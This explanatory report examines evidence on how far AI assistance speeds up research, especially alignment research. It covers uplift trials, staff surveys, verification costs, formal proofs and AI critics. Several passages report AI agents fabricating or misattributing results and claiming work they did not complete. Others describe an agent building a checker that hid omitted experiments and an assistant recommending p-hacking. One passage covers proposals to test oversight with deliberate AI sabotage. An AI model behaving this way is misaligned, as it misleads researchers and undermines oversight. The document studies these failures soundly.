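Two features of the method matter more for research than for ordinary programming. The measured time leaves out some of the time spent checking, because a person who reads results for half an hour without typing adds little or nothing to it. GPT-5 also had instructions to count a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint, so the MATS fellow's four simultaneous experiments, all with critical flaws, could have counted as four successes until the fellow noticed the flaws.

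This makes the highest score hard to interpret. The person with the factor of 11.6 ran more than two main agents at once on average, used Claude Code for over 11 hours a day, and often had ten or more terminal sessions open. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents, and their factors were between 2.1 and 6.3. Running agents in parallel may well be a real gain that METR's trials missed by timing one task at a time, but it may equally produce more work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Epoch AI treats its estimates of engineers' time savings as an upper bound for much the same reason, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

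### Anthropic's figures for its own staff

AI companies have better access to heavy users than METR does, and Anthropic has included staff estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a summary by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk that the forum user wunan reposted. Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated. According to METR's survey report, fewer than 20 people answered. In a group that small, one or two enthusiasts can pull the mean well above the median. The Opus 4.6 card also relied on fewer than 20 responses. For Mythos, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack, its internal chat system.

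Reported speedups have risen quickly. Kwa cites a March 2026 Anthropic survey with a median of 4x. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model reported around 12x on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data when it reviewed these polls, and it gave them very little weight. People had answered with little effort, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and an individual's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't properly check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most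 informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, objecting to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. When a question about productivity doesn't specify speed or value, people may answer in terms of speed, for example by reporting a threefold gain because they did 24 hours' worth of work in eight.

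Kwa took a different route and started from code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, then gives an uplift of

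$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa then relaxed the formula's assumption about how easily coding can stand in for other research work, and the answer hardly moved. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers should be spending less time on it, so an eightfold rise in code implies an enormous speedup per hour, which frees time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they should be spending more time on it, and the implied hourly speedup is smaller. Across the range he considers plausible, the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.91.

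The assumption about code quality is much weaker. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, and adjusting for a similar effect at Anthropic lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 than to 8. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2 and considers 2.5 a reasonable central guess.

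### How much carries over to alignment research

Most of this evidence concerns software. None of these studies timed alignment researchers as a group with and without AI. The seven METR staff come closest, because METR's work is largely experiments on AI systems, but Deng measured only their sessions with a coding agent.

Kwa's formula gives a rough idea of how much uplift could depend on the mix of work. One respondent to the 2022 survey of alignment researchers spent at least 70% of their time coding and debugging. Producing eight times as much code of the same quality would give that person an uplift of about 4.3. For a theorist who codes 10% of the time, the same increase gives about 1.2. These estimates are too pessimistic in assuming that AI does nothing for reading, thinking or writing, and all the doubts about the eightfold figure apply to them too. Still, the gap between them shows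 why an average for programmers, or for Anthropic, can't simply be applied to the whole field.

METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests something closer to research. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't hold back jobs they didn't want to do by hand or inflate the result with extra work.

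However, the 1.8 figure compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't measure what either adds over working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well because the running time immediately shows whether a change has helped, while the deception project had no such ready-made measure.

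## What does it cost to check AI-produced code, analyses and proofs?

A person can check in seconds whether a script runs faster. Most research output takes much longer, and the hours spent checking it can cancel out the time the AI saved.

Suppose a task takes $t$ hours by hand, instructing the AI takes $g$ hours and checking its output takes $v$. The output is usable with probability $p$. If it isn't, the researcher throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is $g + v + (1-p)t$, which is less than $t$ only if

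$$p > \frac{g+v}{t}$$

For a ten-hour task that needs half an hour of instruction, AI saves time if its probability of success, $p$, is above 0.25 when checking takes two hours, or above 0.85 when checking takes eight. An AI that succeeds half the time saves an average of 2.5 hours with two hours of checking, but adds 3.5 hours with eight.

It is pessimistic to assume that all failed work is thrown away. If the researcher can repair a bad output in three hours, the threshold for the eight-hour check falls from 0.85 to 0.5. But even an AI that never failed would only cut the time from ten hours to 8.5, because someone still has to check its work.

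OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to 220 professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version, so using AI saves time only if more than about 28% of its drafts are good enough to use. GPT-4o's work beat the human version 12.5% of the time, and using it would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5's work won 39% of the time, which made the experts 1.12 times as fast. Ignoring the time spent on reviewing and redoing work would have put that speedup at 90 times. The 1.12 figure is probably too low, because a draft can be usable without beating an expert's. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that review time would limit GPT-5's speedup to about 3.6 times even if every draft were good enough.

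### Errors that get through

The formula assumes that checking catches everything. Let $m$ be the share of outputs that are wrong but pass the check, and $c$ the hours that each of these costs later. If $p$ now stands for the share of outputs that pass, rightly or wrongly, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{g+v+mc}{t}$$

With the two-hour check, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.45 if the check misses one error in every 20 outputs and each missed error loses 40 hours. People also make mistakes when they do the work by hand, so $m$ should count only the extra ones. A faster check lowers $v$ but raises $m$, and a timing study measures only the change in $v$.

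Lijo, an independent researcher, calculates how long an error can take to fix before using AI stops saving time. In one experiment, consultants did a task that the organisers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some training in prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, and an error that shapes the next month of experiments wastes far more time than that.

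For alignment research, $m$ is largely a guess. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a test that would give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning and count how many flaws they catch. The author hasn't run it and thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

### Experiment code

Code that crashes is easy to check, but bugs that produce no error take much more work to find. Suppose the code that loads the data shifts every label by one place. If the validation data go through the same code, validation accuracy stays high, while nearly every prediction on correctly labelled test data is wrong. If the test set leaks into the training data, the test score rises because the model has already been trained on the answers.

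*AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, describes a tendency for such code to fail silently. The code catches an error and continues with a default value, and its tests mostly cover cases where nothing goes wrong. If an experiment's script fails to load a third of the dialogues and continues, the average of the rest will still look normal.

A score that looks right is weak evidence that the code is right. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in 22 working machine-learning projects and asked 14 models to repair them. A full repair meant restoring the original score and properly fixing every bug. Claude Opus 5.5 managed this in 95.5% of projects with one bug, but only 13.6% of projects with ten. Even with ten bugs, it recovered 92% of the original score on average. A researcher who checked only the score would have accepted many projects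 that still had bugs.

The hardest bugs to fix were the most realistic ones, such as a badly chosen setting that looks like a reasonable modelling decision. An expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real code. But the models were told to look for bugs, whereas a researcher reading an agent's code doesn't know whether it has any.

The often-repeated figure that coding agents fabricate or invalidate their experimental results in 80% of cases comes from a small sample in *MLR-Bench* (2025). According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), Claude Code reported results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks.

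Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, provide a larger and more recent measurement. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in computational fields, including scientific machine learning, on directions set by scientists who had worked on the original papers. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check:

- In 90, the paper didn't match the code.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
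- In 68, the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't completed.
- In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. Astra was also the judge, and a single violation was enough to fail a paper. When *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had a different model grade 30 of the submissions, that model passed twice as many as Astra had. The 114 is therefore uncertain, and because it describes agents working alone, it is best read as an estimate of what a human checker would face.

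Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong run, metric or experiment. The obvious quick check, searching the logs for the reported number, accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. To catch them, the checker has to find out which run produced each number, which takes longer.

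### Statistical analyses

Even when all the code in a statistical analysis is correct, the conclusion can depend on a choice that nobody mentions. Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks from METR's first developer trial. AI made developers 19% slower when measured by the average proportional change across tasks, and 24% slower when measured by total hours. The second figure rises to 34% without an adjustment for the AI tasks happening to be longer. METR had also reported an unadjusted result, but a reader who sees one number in a summary can't tell that there were others.

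Agents also make it easy to keep trying until something works. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant for analysing product experiments. In some sessions, it recommended p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result counts as statistically significant), for example by dropping data from unfavourable days. Users encouraged this, and one asked whether the effect was significant in any seven-day period.

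If there is no real effect, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Rerunning the final script will reproduce that result exactly, so to catch the problem a reviewer needs the session history, including the comparisons that the agent tried and dropped. The team behind the assistant now audits completed sessions for this problem.

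Checking takes less work when researchers write down the analysis plan before anyone sees the data, as *Silent Revision* did with its coding rules. Checking that the agent followed the plan can take minutes. But the plan may be poor, and a researcher who learns something unexpected from the data will have good reasons to depart from it.

### Formal proofs

Lean checks every step of a proof written in it, so a person needs to read only the theorem statement and the definitions it depends on, and $v$ hardly grows with the length of the proof. The result also depends on the axioms the file assumes, so someone has to confirm that the agent didn't add a convenient axiom or leave a gap. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", lets the file compile with a warning.

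A formal proof can compile even if its theorem doesn't say what the researcher meant. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists examples of this. One file defined a congruent number, a concept from number theory, simply as "True". Another had correct definitions but left out half of the statement.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested AI systems on translating 227 university-level statements into Lean. The best-equipped system produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed as faithful translations. A translation passed only if two language models agreed that it was faithful. This test matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases and sometimes rejected good translations, so the real gap between compiling and being faithful may be somewhat smaller.

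Translating a proof into Lean can also hide the mistake the check was supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that turns students' written proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and Lean rejected the step as written. The system then corrected the error, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A researcher who asks an agent to formalise a flawed argument could likewise get back a valid proof of something else.

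Some errors in translating a theorem into formal language are harmless because they make the theorem impossible to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. If the formal version omits the condition that the set isn't empty, it is false and can't be proved. Errors that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. For example, a theorem that an agent never resists being shut down is trivially true if the definitions give the agent no way to resist. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who checked the definitions against the original worry would notice the problem.

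### What one company did when output doubled

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to remove company-wide trends.

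Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. In their main estimate, He et al. attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

Review changed more clearly. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
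| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up by having people check less. The usual warning signs did not appear. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow soon after an AI-written change.

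That is mildly reassuring for a software company, where customers complain when something breaks. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and can't rule out a loss of quality. Research has even fewer such signals, because nobody withdraws a plot that looks plausible.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked public AI research repositories belonging to 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show a trace. But the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active users of AI may account for it.

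### Making checks cheaper

Writing the tests before the agent starts probably catches the most errors for the effort. The researcher decides in advance what the code should do on cases with known answers. For example, a classifier trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If the agent writes the tests, they can repeat its mistakes. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a completion checker from the same schedule, so the checker reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete.

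Tests also catch only the failures that someone has thought of. Automatic checks in the experiment in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) caught three silent faults before they affected any results, but missed a fourth. A length limit cut off some of the model's replies, mostly in one arm, and the output looked like an ordinary rejection. The resulting effect had a p-value of $9.5 \times 10^{-66}$. After the author fixed the fault and reran the affected parts, the p-value was 0.0625.

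Small steps help because a failure wastes less work. Suppose the ten-hour task has an even chance of coming back usable. With the two-hour check, handing it over whole takes 7.5 hours on average. Now split it into five two-hour steps, each with half an hour of instruction and 0.4 hours of checking. If the steps fail independently, each succeeds with probability $0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.87$, and the total is

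$$5 \times (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.13 \times 2) \approx 5.8 \text{ hours}$$

The advantage of small steps disappears if each one needs about 50 minutes of instruction. They also do little to catch mistakes that are visible only when the parts run together.

There are two ways to replicate an experiment. Rerunning the code with new random seeds shows whether a result was luck, but repeats any bug. Having a second agent rebuild the experiment from the written description is a better test, and should expose the mismatches between paper and code that were common in Lee and colleagues' sample. Rebuilding takes more computing time, and two copies of one model may misread the description in the same way. Formalisation avoids this problem for mathematics, but there is usually no theorem to prove about whether a trained model has become less deceptive.

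A second model can check far more than a person has time to read. Lijo tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of short financial briefs containing nine figures, some with one planted error. When told that 30% of the drafts contained an error, it let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong number. It corrected the error whenever it looked at a line that exposed the mistake. The test covered one model and 40 drafts, and it doesn't show how well models criticise research, but it suggests asking a reviewing model for a record of what it opened as well as a verdict.

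For some checks, an ordinary program is more dependable than a language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces numbers in a paper back to the run that produced them. It could certify only 23% of the claims, but people agreed with 92% of its certifications. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the valid numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The program can handle the easy cases, leaving people to examine the rest.

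A researcher who wants to stop checking an agent's work first needs evidence that the agent is reliable. By Lijo's calculation, she needs to fully check about 300 outputs of the same kind, and find them all correct, to be 95% confident that the agent makes an error in fewer than 1% of such outputs. A new model may have a different error rate, so she would have to start counting again after an upgrade.

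## How far could assistance speed up alignment research as a whole?

Checking is one of several parts of a project that can stay slow while AI speeds up the rest. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the effect on the whole. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves everything else as it was, the total speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If an assistant can help with 80 hours of a 100-hour project and makes that part ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 hours, a speedup of about 3.6. Even an instantaneous assistant would leave the other 20 hours, so the maximum speedup is 5.

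Now suppose the researcher spends 0.2 hours checking for each hour the assisted work would have taken without the assistant. That adds 16 hours, so the project takes 44 hours and the speedup falls to about 2.3. Even an instantaneous assistant would only bring the total down to 36 hours, and better tests could do the same by halving the checking time.

The share $f$ also limits how much a better assistant can help. If AI can help with only 30 of a theorist's 100 hours of work, doing that part ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.37, and no assistant could raise that factor above 1.43.

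### What stays slow

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human review had become a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Working with AI models also gave staff far more ideas, tools and simulations than they could pursue.

Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it enters the codebase. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That would save reviewers real work, but Anthropic could only make the estimate because it had a record of those incidents, and alignment teams rarely have a similar record of their past wrong conclusions.

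Computing power is another constraint. An agent can write a training script in minutes, but how long the training run takes depends on the hardware. AI can ease this constraint too, by making training code faster. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to speed up the code while still passing all correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was.

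METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, according to Infobae, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The finding is also weak evidence about university groups and small non-profits, which can't buy computing power on Anthropic's scale.

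Anthropic estimates that setting research direction, or choosing which questions to pursue, makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, and argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to do it well. If choosing questions took 5% of the time and AI did everything else instantly, research could go at most 20 times faster, by Amdahl's law. This calculation treats choosing questions as a separate task of fixed length. But researchers often learn which questions matter by running experiments and reading the results themselves, so some of the time counted as execution may be part of choosing.

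Agreement among researchers may be the hardest part to speed up, because other people have to read a result, try to reproduce it and argue about what it means. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that defects may not be found until long after publication. An assistant can help people read each paper, but it also gives them more papers to read by helping other researchers write them.

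### Where the formula misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but in practice people with a faster tool do more of whatever the tool is good at. Kwa considers the extreme case in which each unit of progress needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instantaneous coding could at most double useful output. The amount of code would also at most double, because nobody would have a use for more.

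Anthropic's code output per person rose eightfold, so this strict version doesn't describe what happened there. Researchers may have found ways to replace other work with code, for example by running ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The extra code may also have little value. One reader of Kwa's post described a case in between, where people test more product ideas at a lower cost but find good ones about as often as before. Counting lines of code can't show which of these happened.

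The formula also leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The speedup on that job, however large, doesn't shorten any existing project.

AI assistance can speed up research more when a researcher runs several projects at once. Suppose an experiment needs 20 hours of her attention and 60 hours of waiting for the computer. If AI halves the attention needed, a single experiment finishes in 70 hours instead of 80, a speedup of only 1.14. But if she always has enough experiments running to fill her time, she can complete twice as many each month.

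She would also need twice as much computing power. A group whose machines were already in constant use would complete no more experiments than before, although its researchers would have more time to think about them. Attention is also hard to divide between projects, as the MATS fellow's four simultaneous experiments showed.

### What happened at a whole company

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reported that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It also reported that the model was still far from being able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic added that outside testing was consistent with this.

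METR's (2026) testing of Opus 5.5 was limited to ten business days of access and five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR called the evaluation preliminary, and it was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had crossed any threshold in its policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

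Six weeks later, after a much longer investigation inside the company, METR published an estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

The two findings are closer than they look. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, still below Anthropic's twofold mark. But METR's range for the total is 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so AI's contribution could also be well above that mark. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought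 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The published figures for AI research in general measure somewhat different things:

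| Source | Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, cited by thezvi | 1.15–1.3x | Expected speedup for 2026 | Personal forecast |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | No sustained 2x | Pace of development, counting only AI's contribution | Internal measures |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, cited by Infobae | 1.7x | Acceleration of model progress | Data without the newest unreleased models |
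| METR, November 2026, cited by The Indian Express | 1.9x (1.5–2.8x) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| METR, November 2026, cited by Infobae | About 2x (1.3–3x) | Pace of improvement on well-defined tasks | Benchmarks, interviews and other internal data |

METR cautions that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It also says AI may speed up progress further as it takes over more research tasks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended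 the heavy redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Under Amdahl's law, a company whose staff report being twelve times as productive could still be only twice as fast overall. If 55% of the work goes twelve times as fast and the rest does not change, the total speedup is about twofold. The staff figures are too weak to treat this as the explanation, and the calculation leaves out inputs to progress other than labour, such as computing power.

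Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly helps people with their work and makes few fully autonomous contributions. If that is right, METR's finding means that human-directed assistance alone can bring about a large acceleration. In May, METR had objected that Anthropic's risk argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Other organisations may gain less. The main estimate by He and colleagues for their software company was a 46% increase in pull requests.

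### Estimates for alignment research

None of the figures in the table is an estimate for alignment research. A benchmark index measures how capable models are, so it would be the same whether an alignment team at Anthropic had tripled its useful output or made no progress.

Most estimates for alignment research itself are guesses about tools, made before coding agents existed. One view was that tools resembling a search engine might plausibly double a researcher's productivity or, optimistically, increase it five- to tenfold. The argument for a limit was that the user would still have to do the most important thinking. A developer of such tools was aiming for at least a tenfold increase. Neither the estimate nor the target came with a measurement or a precise definition of productivity.

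Coding agents have since taken over much more of the work than those tools could, so the old guesses may be too low for empirical alignment research. The argument for a limit still applies wherever a person has to understand the result before using it. A two- to threefold speedup, as in the 100-hour example with checking, seems reasonable for an experimental team that can get enough computing power. The speedup would be lower for conceptual work, unless AI becomes much better at the parts that now depend on a person's judgment.

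### Why safety's relative speed matters

The tools that speed up alignment research also speed up the research that makes models more capable. Suppose developers will have a more dangerous kind of model in 24 months, and alignment researchers need 18 months to prepare for it, so they would be ready six months early. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, the model arrives in 12 months, and alignment research has to go 1.5 times as fast just to be ready when it arrives.

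This is harder because assistance can't speed up some of the work, such as long training runs, outside review and getting researchers to agree. If that work takes 10 of the 18 months, the other eight months of work must fit into two, which requires a fourfold speedup. If capabilities work goes three times as fast, the top of METR's range, the model arrives in eight months. The researchers would then be late however good their assistants were, because the slow work alone takes 10 months.

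Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure. Developers can usually see whether a model has become better at coding, but if a model hides its misbehaviour, it can be difficult to tell whether a safety method has worked. They also note that governments and other institutions may not speed up along with AI, which would leave less time to turn safety findings into rules even if safety and capabilities research accelerated equally.

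There are also reasons for optimism. Many alignment experiments need far less computing power than training a leading model, so a shortage of computing power may hold them back less. AI agents leave extensive logs of their work and can be monitored continuously in ways that people wouldn't accept for themselves. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight. But as Chan and colleagues point out, they could also use it to make models more capable, which would create more to oversee.

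### What companies could track

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and development. Several would compare the speed of safety and capabilities work directly:

- **Evaluations:** Companies could track whether models are improving as quickly on safety research tasks as on capabilities research tasks.
- **Randomised comparisons:** People working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams would do the same tasks in both areas. This would give better evidence than a benchmark for AI alone, but recruiting skilled participants is expensive.
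- **Staff surveys:** Safety teams and teams that train new models would report how much AI speeds up each kind of task.

Other metrics concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Time-tracking software could show whether researchers are spending more time reviewing AI output. Companies could sample pull requests and experimental analyses to see how many have defects and when people found them. They could also instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and measure how often their oversight catches it. Finally, they could record incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research.

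Some metrics would be hard to interpret on their own. A falling headcount could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it could also rise before full automation because AI makes each researcher more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions would be especially worrying if defects in AI-produced work were also increasing. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive data confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

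Surveys are the easiest place to start. People overestimate how much AI helps them, but if safety and capabilities staff do so by the same proportion, the ratio between their answers would still be informative. They may not, because researchers whose results are harder to check have fewer chances to discover that they overestimated. Benchmarks avoid self-reports, but the safety tasks easiest to score automatically are probably those most like capabilities work. A benchmark built from them could show safety research keeping up with capabilities research even if its conceptual part had hardly sped up.

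## How well do language models criticise drafts, arguments and experimental designs?

Criticism is a good task for models working under human direction because a person can often check a reported flaw more easily than find it. Suppose a model reports that a researcher's baseline had half as much training as her new method. She might never have thought to look, but she can check the claim herself in a minute by comparing two configuration files.

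Some of a model's objections are hard to check. If it objects that a researcher's metric doesn't capture deception, she may need an afternoon to decide whether it is right. She may also spend time on objections that are false or trivial. If the model misses an important flaw, that can do more harm than the wasted time, because she may take the lack of an objection as a sign that the work is sound.

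### Counting hits and false alarms

Precision is the share of a critic's objections that are valid, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{valid objections}}{\text{all objections raised}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{flaws found}}{\text{all flaws present}}$$

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports the precision and recall of an AI tool that checks published AI papers for mistakes. The tool flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes, and the tool found 60% of them. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, the 60 papers contained about 438 (263/0.6), and it missed about 175, or three per paper.

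Precision was 83%, but the researchers considered only 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, about 27% of everything flagged. If each flag took five minutes to check, a person would spend about 18 minutes per substantive mistake found.

The lower a critic's recall, the less reassuring it is when the critic finds no flaws. Suppose half of a team's experimental designs have a serious flaw, and a critic finds 60% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 designs, it passes the 50 sound ones and 20 flawed ones, so a design that passes still has a 29% chance of being seriously flawed.

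Running a critic model repeatedly raises the chance of finding an error but gives people more issues to check. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, give the example of a model that lists ten issues per run, with a 10% chance each time of including the critical error. Ten runs produce about 100 issues, but if the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none of them includes the error ($0.9^{10}$).

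### From OpenAI's critics to peer review

Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques could help people find flaws in summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws when they could see the critiques, in roughly the same time. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, though they also found more major ones. The model had been trained on data from the same pool of people, so its critiques probably matched what they would count as a flaw unusually well.

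*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested model critiques of code. People preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring AI errors. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they invented some. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. This is how human-directed criticism is supposed to work, with the model finding most of the bugs and people reducing the false reports.

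Around the same time, other researchers had GPT-4 comment on whole papers. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 57.4% of 308 researchers found its comments helpful. On average, 31% to 39% of its points overlapped with those of human reviewers, about the same overlap as between two human reviewers.

The machine-learning conference ICLR ran a randomised trial of AI criticism of peer reviews, rather than of the papers themselves. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). It privately alerted reviewers to vague comments, unprofessional remarks and questions already answered in the paper, and they could ignore its feedback.

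Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of 22,364 in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the feedback because it leaves out reviews the system rated as already good enough. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, which is still more than double the control group's share. Researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the updated reviews as clearer and more informative. The trial is good evidence that people act on specific, optional criticism, but it doesn't show whether models can find flaws in research, because the system never raised new objections to a paper.

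### Drafts

To test that ability, researchers need papers with known errors. They can plant errors in sound papers. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) did this in *FLAWS* to create 713 papers, each with an error that undermines a key claim. Researchers can also collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake, as Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* for a dataset called SPOT. Planting gives an exact answer key, but a language model usually writes the errors, so they may be the kind that language models detect.

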